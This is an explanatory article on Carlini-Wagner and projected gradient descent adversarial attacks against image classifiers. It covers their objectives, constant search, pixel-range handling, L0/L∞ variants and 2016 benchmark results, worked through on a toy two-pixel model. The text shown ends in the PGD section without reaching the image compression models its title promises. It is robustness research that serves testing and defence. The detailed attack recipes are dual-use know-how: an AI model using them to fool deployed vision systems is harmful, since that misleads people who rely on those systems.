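# Carlini and Wagner attacks and projected gradient descent: how they work and how they carry over to image compression models

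## What problem does a whitebox attack solve?

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a machine learning model give a wrong or damaging output. In the most studied case, the input is a photograph and the model is a classifier, which assigns the photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but the classifier assigns it to the wrong class.

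Two methods for finding such inputs have become standard. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an attack that searches for the smallest change that makes a model fail. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for the most damaging change within a fixed limit. Both are whitebox attacks, meaning the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute with them. Researchers developed these methods against classifiers, which are simpler targets and the source of most of the vocabulary. They later applied the same ideas to neural codecs, which are networks that compress and reconstruct images.

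### From pixels to a label

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, usually scaled from 0 for black to 1 for white, so an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 numbers. A colour image has three per pixel. The network's layers turn these numbers into one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest probability. Softmax doesn't change the order of the scores, so this is also the class with the largest logit.

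For example, suppose a classifier takes an image with two pixels, x = (0.6, 0.3), and has two classes with logits Z1 = 2·x1 and Z2 = 2·x2. The logits are 1.2 and 0.6, so class 1 leads by 0.6. Softmax gives it a probability of about 0.65, and the classifier labels the image class 1. Suppose this label is correct.

Training needs a single number that measures how wrong the network is. For classifiers, this is normally the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. The loss is near zero when the network is confident and right, and it grows without limit as the probability of the true class falls toward zero. For the toy image, it is −log 0.65, or about 0.43.

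The gradient of this loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. A training algorithm uses backpropagation to compute the slopes with respect to the weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to compute the slopes with respect to the pixels, which show how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. In the toy case, the gradient at x is roughly (−0.71, +0.71), so darkening the first pixel or brightening the second raises the loss.

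### How much change counts as small

An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and a classifier that labels it "dog" is correct. The definition therefore needs a measure of how much the image changes. The change is called the perturbation, δ, and the altered image is x + δ, where x is the original. Carlini and Wagner list three commonly used measures. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, regardless of how many pixels change.

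Different norms can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders, so a robustness figure means very little unless the norm is given. In the toy image, raising the second pixel from 0.3 to 0.62 puts class 2 ahead. That change has an L0 norm of 1 and L2 and L∞ norms of 0.32. Darkening the first pixel and brightening the second by 0.16 each also puts class 2 ahead. This change has a higher L0 norm of 2, because it moves both pixels, but a lower L2 norm of about 0.23 and a lower L∞ norm of 0.16.

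None of the three matches human perception well. For example, a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same, but the L2 distance may be large. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm limits are a highly restricted model of real threats. They defend these limits as a minimum test because a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers, though passing does not show that it would withstand them.

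An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label the attacker picked in advance, which is harder. The distinction disappears with two classes but matters a good deal with a thousand. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that an untargeted attack on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Carlini and Wagner consider only targeted attacks and report results for three choices of wrong class: one drawn at random, the one that proved easiest to reach, and the hardest.

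### Two ways to pose the search

With these pieces, an attack becomes an optimisation problem, and there are two common ways to write it down. One asks for the nearest failure:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to: the label of x + δ is wrong (or equals the chosen target), and every pixel stays between 0 and 1.

The other fixes a budget ε, the largest norm that δ may have, and asks for the worst outcome within it:

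maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and every pixel stays between 0 and 1,

where L is the loss and y the true label. The usual names, which *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of attack methods, also uses, are minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack belongs to the minimum-norm family and PGD to the fixed-budget family.

If an attacker could solve both problems exactly, the minimum-norm answer would show whether a given budget is enough. In the toy classifier, the two logits are equal when the two pixels are equal, and the smallest change in the L∞ norm that achieves this moves each pixel by 0.15, to (0.45, 0.45). An attacker can therefore flip the prediction with any budget above 0.15 but none below it. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images that are correctly classified and whose nearest adversarial example is more than ε away. One set of minimum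 distances gives the robust accuracy for every ε, whereas a fixed-budget attack has to run again for each.

In practice, attackers solve both problems only approximately, because the loss of a deep network is a nonconvex function of the pixels. The budget is easy to enforce, since a pixel that has changed too much can be moved back within the limit. The condition that the label be wrong is harder to handle, because the label switches abruptly from right to wrong and so provides no useful gradient for gradient descent. An attacker who wants the smallest change must therefore first replace that condition with a smooth function. Most of Carlini and Wagner's work was finding a good replacement.

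A minimum-norm attack stops just past the boundary between two classes, while a fixed-budget attack uses its whole budget to make the wrong answer as confident as possible. Biggio, Corona and colleagues preferred fixed-budget attacks in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013, reposted in 2017) because a defender can undo an attack that barely crosses the boundary by slightly shifting the decision threshold.

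Whichever problem the attacker works on, a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest change that would succeed. If a change of size 0.2 succeeds, the smallest is no larger than 0.2, but it could be smaller. A failed attack gives no bound. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) reports that different minimum-norm solvers, or even two configurations of the same solver, may return different answers for the same image, so solvers do not always find the smallest change in practice.

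### Why evaluators assume full access

Whitebox attacks test a system against the worst-case adversary, which is why NIST (2025), the US standards institute, accepts what it calls a very strong assumption. Few real attackers have a copy of the weights. Carlini and colleagues also defend the assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from security engineering, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if she can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. New random numbers for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, since an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

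Hiding a model's weights also protects it less than it might seem. An attacker who can only send queries to a model can train a substitute on its answers, attack the substitute with full access, and send the resulting inputs to the original. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner call the whitebox assumption realistic as well as conservative. A model that truly withstands an attacker who has its weights also withstands one who lacks them, but surviving the weaker attacker doesn't show that it would survive the stronger one. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes whitebox testing as the most common setting in robustness research, because it permits the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately.

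Such tests are useful even where nobody expects an attack. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. Following the gradient is a way to search for that failure directly.

Some people who perturb images need blackbox attacks, which work without access to the model, more than whitebox ones. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of people who alter their own pictures to protect them, treats the blackbox case as the more demanding one, because someone who wants to defeat a commercial face recognition service cannot inspect it. A whitebox result measures the model but is a poor forecast of what attackers will try first, since actual criminals may not use gradients. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that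 the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which had been made by cropping, masking and blurring.

### The attacks that came before

Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. NIST dates their use against linear spam filters to 2004 and credits two groups with independently finding in 2013 that gradient-based optimisation produces them efficiently.

Biggio and colleagues wanted malicious PDF files to pass a malware detector. They gave their attacker what they called perfect knowledge of the classifier and limited how far the modified file could be from the original. The attacker steps down the gradient of the detector's score and, whenever a step goes beyond that limit, projects the point back onto the edge of the permitted region. PGD uses the same two steps. They also added an optional term that pulls the attack towards regions with many legitimate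 files, because plain gradient descent can reach regions where the classifier has seen no data and its score means little.

The other group worked on images and gave adversarial examples their name. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the minimum-norm problem with a target label and met the difficulty that the label condition has no slope. Their way round it was a penalty. They minimised

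c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, target),

keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The constant c sets the price of distance. If it is too high, the optimiser barely moves the image and the label stays put; if it is too low, the label changes but the image moves farther than it had to. So they solved the problem repeatedly for different values of c, looking for the one that gave the closest success. The solver was L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves, and the attack took its name from it.

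The attack worked on every network and image tested. One small network for handwritten digits misclassified 1.64% of its test images. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root-mean-square, on a 0 to 1 scale) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of 0.1 caused no errors and noise of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. Some examples also fooled networks they weren't made for. Those made for a somewhat larger network fooled this one 20.3% of the time, though the rate was as low as 2% between other pairs.

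Solving a fresh series of optimisation problems for every image was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cut the work to a single gradient. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) belongs to the fixed-budget family, with the budget in the L∞ norm:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇x L(x, y)).

∇x L(x, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and sign reduces each non-zero slope to +1 or −1. Every pixel with a non-zero slope therefore moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target label and subtracts the step to lower that loss.

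On the toy image, the gradient's signs are (−1, +1). With ε = 0.1, FGSM gives (0.5, 0.4), with logits 1.0 and 0.8. The loss rises from 0.44 to about 0.60, but the label is still class 1. With ε = 0.16, FGSM gives (0.44, 0.46), with logits 0.88 and 0.92, and the label changes.

FGSM failed at 0.1 because no change within that budget would have worked. The gap between the toy model's logits is a linear function of the pixels, so the model is a case of logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues note that, for logistic regression, FGSM finds exactly the most damaging change within the budget.

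The toy classifier is unusually hard to fool because it has only two pixels. Each contributes 2, so each unit of ε closes the gap by 4. In a linear classifier with 784 pixels that each contribute 2, each unit of ε closes the gap by 1,568, and a lead of 0.6 disappears at an ε of about 0.0004. That is a tenth of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this as the explanation of adversarial examples in general. They argued that many tiny changes pushing the same way add up to a large one, and that deep networks are linear enough to be vulnerable. Their evidence was how well such a crude attack worked. With ε = 0.25 on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, a maxout network (a type of deep network with piecewise linear units) misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

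FGSM has held up better than the linearity explanation behind it. If that explanation were right, an image and its FGSM counterpart should lie in a region where the network behaves as a single linear function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, with more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones.

That non-linearity is a good reason to take more than one step. A gradient describes the loss at the point where the attacker computed it, and after a long step the slopes may have changed. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps, recomputing the gradient at each and clipping any pixel that had strayed more than ε from its original value. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, with the gradient taken at the current image, the update is

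x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇x L(x(t), y)) ),

where x(t) is the image after t steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the allowed region. For the L∞ norm, projecting just means clipping each pixel. Π has to act on the whole altered image. Carlini and Wagner, in their summary of the method, print the clip around the individual step instead, and with a step smaller than ε that clip does nothing, so the steps could add up to a change well beyond the budget.

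On the toy image, with ε = 0.16 and α = 0.05, three steps lead to (0.45, 0.45). A fourth step would reach (0.40, 0.50), but the projection moves it back to (0.44, 0.46), the point FGSM reached in one step. Iteration gains nothing here because the slopes never change sign.

Iterating the attack helps a lot on a deep network. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, using all 50,000 validation images. Pixel values ran from 0 to 255, and each step of the iterated attack changed a pixel by 1. FGSM roughly halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest perturbation budgets (ε), but larger budgets reduced it little further until ε passed 32, when the changes were also starting to make the images hard for people to recognize. The iterated attack made finer changes and fooled the network more often than FGSM for ε below 48. A targeted variant, which aimed each image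 at the class the network considered least likely, caused most images to be misclassified even at relatively small ε.

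## How does the Carlini and Wagner attack find the smallest change that works?

The L-BFGS attack minimised the sum of the distance from the original image and a penalty for failing to produce the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner kept this approach but changed the penalty, its weight relative to the distance, the optimiser, and the method for keeping pixel values in range. Their main attack measures distance in the L2 norm. They also built attacks for the L0 and L∞ norms, which need extra steps because gradient descent handles those norms badly.

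### A smooth substitute for the label

The attack starts from the minimum-norm problem with a target class t. Carlini and Wagner replace the condition that the label be t with a function f that changes gradually with the pixels and is zero or negative exactly when the label is t. The function they chose compares logits:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)i : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)t, 0 ).

Z(x′)i is the logit of class i for the altered image x′, and the inner maximum is the largest logit among all the classes except the target. The function f, called the margin loss, is the amount by which this maximum exceeds the target's logit, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. For the toy image (0.6, 0.3) with class 2 as the target, f is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6.

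The next step moves f into the quantity to be minimised:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ), subject to: every pixel stays between 0 and 1.

The constant c sets how much the label term counts relative to the distance. It multiplies the label term, whereas in the L-BFGS attack it multiplied the distance, so a small c gives a small change that may not fool the classifier. Squaring the distance doesn't alter which of two images is closer, and the squared distance has a simple gradient.

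In the toy classifier, the best change darkens the first pixel and brightens the second by the same amount, a. So δ = (−a, a), the squared distance is 2a², and the lead of class 1 shrinks to 0.6 − 4a. The attack therefore minimises

2a² + c·max(0.6 − 4a, 0).

While class 1 leads, the slope of this expression is 4a − 4c, which is zero at a = c. With c = 0.1, the attack moves each pixel by 0.1 and stops at (0.5, 0.4), where the label is still class 1. Any c below 0.15 also fails. With c at 0.15 or above, the minimum is at a = 0.15, where the two classes tie at (0.45, 0.45). Going further would add distance without reducing f, so even c = 100 gives the same answer. The L2 length of the change is about 0.21, and the label flips once the image moves slightly past the tie.

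### Searching for c

Carlini and Wagner state that there is always a value of c for which the penalised problem has the same solution as the original one. This value differs from image to image, so the attack has to search for it.

A c that is too large does no harm in the toy classifier, but it does in a deep network. The first steps then reduce f as fast as possible regardless of distance, and gradient descent can end at an adversarial example much farther away than necessary. Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, while above 1 it always succeeded but with larger changes. They use the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, this gave a distance within 5% of the best that any c achieved, and in 98% of cases it came within 30%.

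Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, the program for the L2 attack, starts with c = 0.001 and multiplies it by 10 until the attack succeeds. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked. By default it makes nine trials. On the toy image, with an exact optimiser, these would be:

- 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, which fail;
- 1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125 and 0.15625, which succeed;
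- 0.128125, which fails.

The program returns the closest successful image from any iteration of any trial, so it loses nothing when the last trial fails.

Each trial uses the Adam optimiser to look for the minimum. Adam is a form of gradient descent that keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to set a separate step for each variable. Carlini and Wagner also tried ordinary gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. All three found equally good adversarial examples, but Adam found them much faster. In 92% of runs it came within 95% of the optimum in 1,000 iterations, but Carlini and Wagner ran it for 10,000. Nine trials of that length take 90,000 gradient computations for a single image, which is the main reason the attack is slow. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples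 Library* (2016) suggests fixing c in advance to save time, though this skips the search for the smallest value that works.

### Keeping pixels in range

In a valid image, every pixel value lies between black and white. A variant of L-BFGS enforces such limits itself, but Adam doesn't, so Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to add them.

One way to keep pixel values valid is to clip them to the range from 0 to 1 after each step. Carlini and Wagner call this projected gradient descent, although it enforces only the pixel range, not a limit on the size of the change. Clipping can disrupt optimisers such as Adam, whose next step depends on past steps, because it changes the image without updating the optimiser's running averages.

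Another option is to leave the variables alone and clip the image only when computing f. This avoids the conflict with the optimiser but creates flat spots. If a pixel's variable has risen to 1.3, the network receives 1, and a small change to the variable doesn't alter that input. The slope of f is zero there, so it gives gradient descent no indication that a darker pixel would be better.

The third way, which they adopted, is to describe each pixel by a new variable w that can take any value:

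x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so x′ always lies between 0 and 1. The optimiser adjusts w instead of the pixel. In the toy image, the pixel values 0.6 and 0.3 correspond to w values of about 0.20 and −0.42, and the solution, 0.45 for both pixels, corresponds to −0.10. A pixel of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, so Carlini shrinks the image's range very slightly before converting it.

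With the substitution in place, the complete L2 attack is to choose w so as to

minimise ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖² + c·f(½(tanh(w) + 1)).

Tanh has little measured benefit over ordinary clipping. With the margin loss and random target classes on MNIST, the average distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step, and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective. Tanh is mostly more convenient, since any optimiser can work on w without modification.

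### Random starts and whole pixel values

Gradient descent can settle in a local minimum, a point that is better than everything near it but not the best overall. To reduce this risk, Carlini and Wagner also start the attack from several random points in a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far, since anything farther away would be no improvement. The extra starts reduced the average distance by 12%, so a single run often misses the smallest change. Carlini's program omits this step and starts every trial at the original image, so running it unmodified gives a weaker attack.

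The optimiser treats pixels as continuous numbers, but an ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attack ends by rounding them. This hardly matters for crude attacks, because an FGSM step of 0.1 is about 25 levels and rounding moves a pixel by at most half a level. But an attack that stops just past the boundary can fail after rounding. The toy solution of 0.45 is 114.75 levels, so both pixels round to 115 and the logits are equal again. Lowering the first pixel to 114 fixes this. When rounding spoils a real attack, Carlini and Wagner similarly change one pixel value at a time until the attack works again. This repair never failed, and they report all success rates for rounded images.

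### Asking for a confident mistake

To avoid results that barely cross the boundary and are easy to undo, an attacker can use a parameter κ (kappa), which Carlini and Wagner added to make the attack continue further:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)i : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)t, −κ ).

The only difference is that f stops falling at −κ instead of zero, so further changes to the input can keep lowering f until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by κ. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes κ as the minimum robustness the attacker wants the adversarial example to have.

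On the toy image, the attack now stops where 0.6 − 4a = −κ, or a = 0.15 + κ/4. With κ = 0.2, each pixel moves by 0.2, giving pixel values of (0.4, 0.5) and logits of 0.8 and 1.0. The L2 distance rises from 0.21 to 0.28, and the smallest c that reaches the required margin rises from 0.15 to 0.2. A c of 0.17 would flip the label with a margin of only 0.08, which Carlini's program counts as a failure.

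For their main results, Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero because they wanted the smallest changes. They used larger values to study transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one network also fools another. They trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, then attacked one and tried the results on the other. The transfer rate rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second network had defensive distillation, a training method meant to stop attacks, full transfer required a κ of 40. Because κ is measured in logits, the same value can require different amounts of change on different networks. If all the toy classifier's logits were ten times larger, every label would stay the same, but κ = 0.2 would require only a tenth of the extra change.

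### Comparing seven objectives

The margin loss was one of seven candidates for f. Carlini and Wagner tested each candidate with all three ways of keeping pixels in range, on 1,000 random cases, with 20 search steps for c and 10,000 iterations of Adam per step. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, but reported only the MNIST figures because the candidates ranked the same on both.

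The table gives the results for randomly chosen target classes. Each cell shows the mean distance over successful attacks, followed by the success rate. F stands for the softmax probabilities, Z for the logits and i for any class other than t. A superscript plus means that negative values are replaced with zero, and softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z) is a smooth version of that operation.

| Objective, as printed | tanh | Clip after each step | Clip inside objective |
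|---|---|---|---|
| f1: −cross-entropy for t + 1 | 4.35 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) |
| f2: (max Fi − Ft)⁺ | 3.22 (44%) | 15.06 (74%) | 8.99 (63%) |
| f3: softplus(max Fi − Ft) − log 2 | 3.47 (44%) | 15.84 (74%) | 9.55 (63%) |
| f4: (0.5 − Ft)⁺ | 4.03 (55%) | 7.60 (71%) | 7.49 (71%) |
| f5: −log(2Ft − 2) | 3.58 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) |
| f6: (max Zi − Zt)⁺ | 3.47 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
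| f7: softplus(max Zi − Zt) − log 2 | 3.53 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) |

Two of the formulas contain errors as printed. f1 has the wrong sign, so minimising it would make the target class less likely. f5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, since a probability can't exceed 1. The functions Carlini and Wagner ran must have been different.

The margin loss, f6, did best. Objectives f2, f3 and f4, which use the probabilities directly, did badly. With tanh they failed in about half the cases, so their low average distances come only from the easier ones. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, succeeded every time, and with tanh its changes were about 25% larger than those of the margin loss. Carlini and Wagner describe the gap between the best and worst objectives as a factor of three. They also name cross-entropy as the worst, which the printed figures don't support.

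Carlini and Wagner explain the differences by whether a single value of c suits the whole search. They moved in a straight line from original images to their adversarial examples and found that the target's logit changed almost linearly along the way, with a correlation above 0.9. Softmax turns this steady rise into an S-shaped curve, so the target's probability hardly changes at first, then climbs steeply near the boundary. An objective based on that probability needs an enormous c to change the image at all (about a million on average for f4), but the same c is far too large once the slope steepens.

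Carlini and Wagner say that a similar argument applies to cross-entropy, and report an average slope of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. The small slope at the original image is hard to reconcile with cross-entropy for the target class. That loss takes the logarithm of the target's probability, Ft, which removes the flat start. Its slope with respect to the target's logit is Ft − 1, or nearly −1 when Ft is close to zero. Such a small slope would be more typical of cross-entropy for the correct class, which is flat when the network assigns that class a high probability.

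Another weakness of cross-entropy is that it never reaches zero, so a larger change can still reduce the loss a little, however high the wrong class's probability already is. Carlini and Wagner report that this leads gradient descent to adversarial examples that are very strong but very far from the original image. In the toy classifier with c = 1, the margin loss moves each pixel by 0.15, while cross-entropy for class 2 moves each by about 0.33 and would stop at 0.15 only if c were exactly 0.3.

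A careful search for c removes most of this problem. With two classes, f7 is the same as cross-entropy apart from a constant, and it came within 2% of the margin loss. The comparison is therefore strong evidence for using logits instead of probabilities, but weaker evidence that the exact form of the margin loss matters. The margin loss's practical advantage is that it still works when c is poorly chosen.

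### Changing as few pixels as possible

The L0 norm counts changed pixels, so it jumps by whole numbers and has no useful slope. Carlini and Wagner get around this by using the L2 attack to find out which pixels matter least:

1. Allow every pixel to change, and run the L2 attack.
2. Estimate how much each pixel's change contributed to reducing f, by multiplying the change by the slope of f at that pixel.
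3. Freeze the pixel that contributed least at its original value.
4. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, and repeat until it fails. The last successful image is the answer.

In the toy classifier, the first run moves both pixels by 0.15, and they contribute equally. If the attack freezes the first pixel, the next run has to brighten the second from 0.3 to just over 0.6. Freezing the second pixel too would leave nothing to change, so the attack returns the one-pixel solution. Its L2 distance is 0.3 instead of 0.21, but the L0 norm counts only how many pixels change.

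The slope matters in step 2 because freezing whichever pixel changed least, though simpler, led to solutions with 1.5 times as many changed pixels. The printed rule freezes the pixel with the smallest product of slope and change. A change that reduces f has a negative product, so the rule, taken literally, would freeze the most useful pixel. Carlini (2016) avoids this in *l0_attack.py* by comparing absolute values. He also freezes several pixels per round when their contributions are small, and starts each round from the previous solution, because freezing a few more pixels usually changes the solution only slightly.

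The main alternative at the time was the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues developed. JSMA works in the opposite direction, starting with no changed pixels and adding them in pairs. At each step, it chooses the pair whose slopes suggest the greatest benefit to the target class. Carlini and Wagner argue that removing pixels is better because a complete adversarial example shows which changes were unnecessary, whereas adding pixels requires guessing which will be useful.

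### Limiting the largest change

The L∞ norm has a slope only for the pixel with the largest change. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49. Gradient descent on c·f + ‖δ‖∞ reduces the first change but doesn't penalise the second, so after the next step the first may be at 0.49 and the second at 0.50. The penalty then applies only to the second pixel, and the optimiser can alternate like this almost indefinitely without reducing both changes.

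Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change larger than a threshold τ (tau):

minimise c·f(x + δ) + Σi (|δi| − τ)⁺.

Carlini and Wagner print δi without absolute value signs, but the penalty also has to count pixels that darken too much. In the example above, a threshold of 0.45 penalises both pixels, so both changes shrink. The threshold, τ, starts at 1. If the attack finds a solution in which every change is below τ, then τ falls by 10% and the attack runs again from that solution. Otherwise the search ends. In the toy classifier, 18 reductions bring τ to 0.1501, just above the 0.15 change that each pixel needs. The 19th brings it to 0.135, which is too small.

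The L0 and L∞ attacks choose c more simply than the L2 attack does. They start with a very small value, such as 0.0001, double it after each failure, and give up if it passes a fixed limit.

### How the attacks compared in 2016

Carlini and Wagner tested their attacks on an MNIST network with 99.5% accuracy, a CIFAR-10 network with 80% accuracy, and Inception v3 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images from each dataset. The results date from 2016 and compare the attacks with others available then. The table covers attacks that target a randomly chosen wrong class. It gives the success rate and the mean distance over successful attacks, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. JSMA-Z computes its slopes from the logits and JSMA-F from the softmax probabilities.

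| Norm and attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: Carlini and Wagner | 16 (100%) | 13 (100%) | 410 (100%) |
| L0: JSMA-Z | 56 (100%) | 58 (100%) | (0%) |
| L0: JSMA-F | 45 (100%) | 110 (100%) | (0%) |
| L2: Carlini and Wagner | 1.76 (100%) | 0.33 (100%) | 0.96 (100%) |
| L∞: Carlini and Wagner | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) |
| L∞: FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
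| L∞: iterated sign method | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) |

The L2 distance of 1.76 on MNIST is about half the 3.47 in the comparison of objectives. The two would roughly agree if the 3.47 were a squared distance, so it is safer not to compare numbers across the two tables.

The L2 attack's main competitor was DeepFool, which treats the network as if it were linear, steps to the nearest class boundary under that assumption, and repeats until the label changes. DeepFool is untargeted, so Carlini and Wagner compared it with their own results for the easiest wrong class. Their attack changed images by a distance of 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.11 and 0.85 for DeepFool. In an untargeted comparison on ImageNet, the distances were 0.32 for their attack and 0.91 for DeepFool.

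The gains in the L0 norm were also large. Carlini and Wagner couldn't run JSMA on ImageNet because searching all pairs of pixels in a 299 by 299 colour image takes about 2³⁶ operations per step. They recorded this as a failure, so its success rate of zero isn't evidence that it chooses pixels badly. Their attack changed 410 pixels on average, less than half a percent of the image. On MNIST it changed 16 of 784 pixels, about 2%, and the changes were visible.

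In the L∞ norm, the new attack had little advantage over the iterated sign method. The distances were close on MNIST and almost equal on CIFAR-10, where the iterated method did better for the easiest wrong class (0.0078 against 0.0092). That result contradicts Carlini and Wagner's claim that their attacks found closer adversarial examples in every case. The clearest gain was on ImageNet when the target was the class the network gave the lowest probability. The new attack needed a change of 0.01 there, and the iterated method needed 0.03.

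On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attacks needed an average change of 0.004, or about one level out of 255. The average was 0.006, or one and a half levels, for a random target and about two and a half levels for the least likely class. Carlini and Wagner also say they could produce any label they wanted by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes it by one level. That claim is too strong for an average target, although the changes needed would still be very hard to see.

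Another experiment started from a completely black image and looked for the smallest change that would make the MNIST network classify it as each digit. When Papernot and colleagues tried this with JSMA, some of the resulting digits were recognisable to people. None of the results from the new attacks looked like a digit, since an attack that gets closer to the smallest change can succeed with less resemblance to the target class.

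This precision takes time. The L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though only about 10 times slower than the iterated sign method. The L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than a version of JSMA that Carlini and Wagner had themselves made 50 times faster. They didn't publish exact times because only some of the programs ran many attacks in parallel, but no attack took more than a few minutes per image. That is fast enough for an attacker altering one picture, but a serious problem for someone who needs new adversarial examples for every batch of training data. Later minimum-norm attacks were faster. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and Oliveira, 2018) reports comparable L2 distances after as few as 100 iterations.

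## How does projected gradient descent search within a fixed limit?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) keeps the perturbation within a fixed limit ε. Its objective has no distance term to balance against the label term, so PGD doesn't need the constant c or the long search for its value.

For the L∞ norm, the update is the one already given for the iterated sign method:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇x L(x(t), y)) ).

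Each step of size α follows the signs of the slopes, and the projection Π returns the image to the allowed region if the step left it. The steps increase the loss, even though the method is called descent. Mądry and colleagues describe it as descent on the negative of the loss, and Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) keep the usual name in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* but note that the steps go up. The main practical difference from the earlier iterated method is that PGD starts from a random point in the allowed region, often several times.

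### Why the step uses only signs

Close to the current image, the loss is roughly linear. A small step r changes it by about

g1·r1 + g2·r2 + … + gn·rn,

where g is the gradient and each term belongs to one pixel value. If no value may move by more than α, each term is largest when its pixel moves the full α in the direction of its slope. The best step is therefore r = α · sign(g). Chan (2020) derives the sign step this way in a set of lecture notes.

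Under an L2 limit, the pixels share one allowance, so it pays to spend more of it on the steeper slopes. The best step of length α points straight along the gradient:

r = α · g / ‖g‖₂.

If the gradient is (4, 3) and the step size α is 0.1, the L2 step is (0.08, 0.06) and the L∞ step is (0.1, 0.1). If the second gradient component were only 0.03, the L2 step would barely change the second pixel. The L∞ step would still change it by 0.1, because the L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately.

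Both rules discard the overall size of the gradient. This helps with cross-entropy, whose gradient can be tiny when the network is confident in the correct class. Without this, a step proportional to the gradient would barely move the image. Mądry and colleagues similarly explain that they use signs because this makes the step size easier to choose.

### Returning to the allowed region

The projection replaces an image outside the allowed region with the nearest image inside it. Gowal and colleagues define "nearest" by Euclidean distance, even when the budget uses another norm. For the L∞ norm, the allowed region is a box, and the projection treats each pixel separately. If z is the image after the step and x the original, then

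Π(z)i = min( max(zi, xi − ε, 0), xi + ε, 1 ).

This enforces both the budget and the valid pixel range. For the L2 norm, the projection shrinks the whole change δ = z − x if it is too long:

Π(z) = x + δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂).

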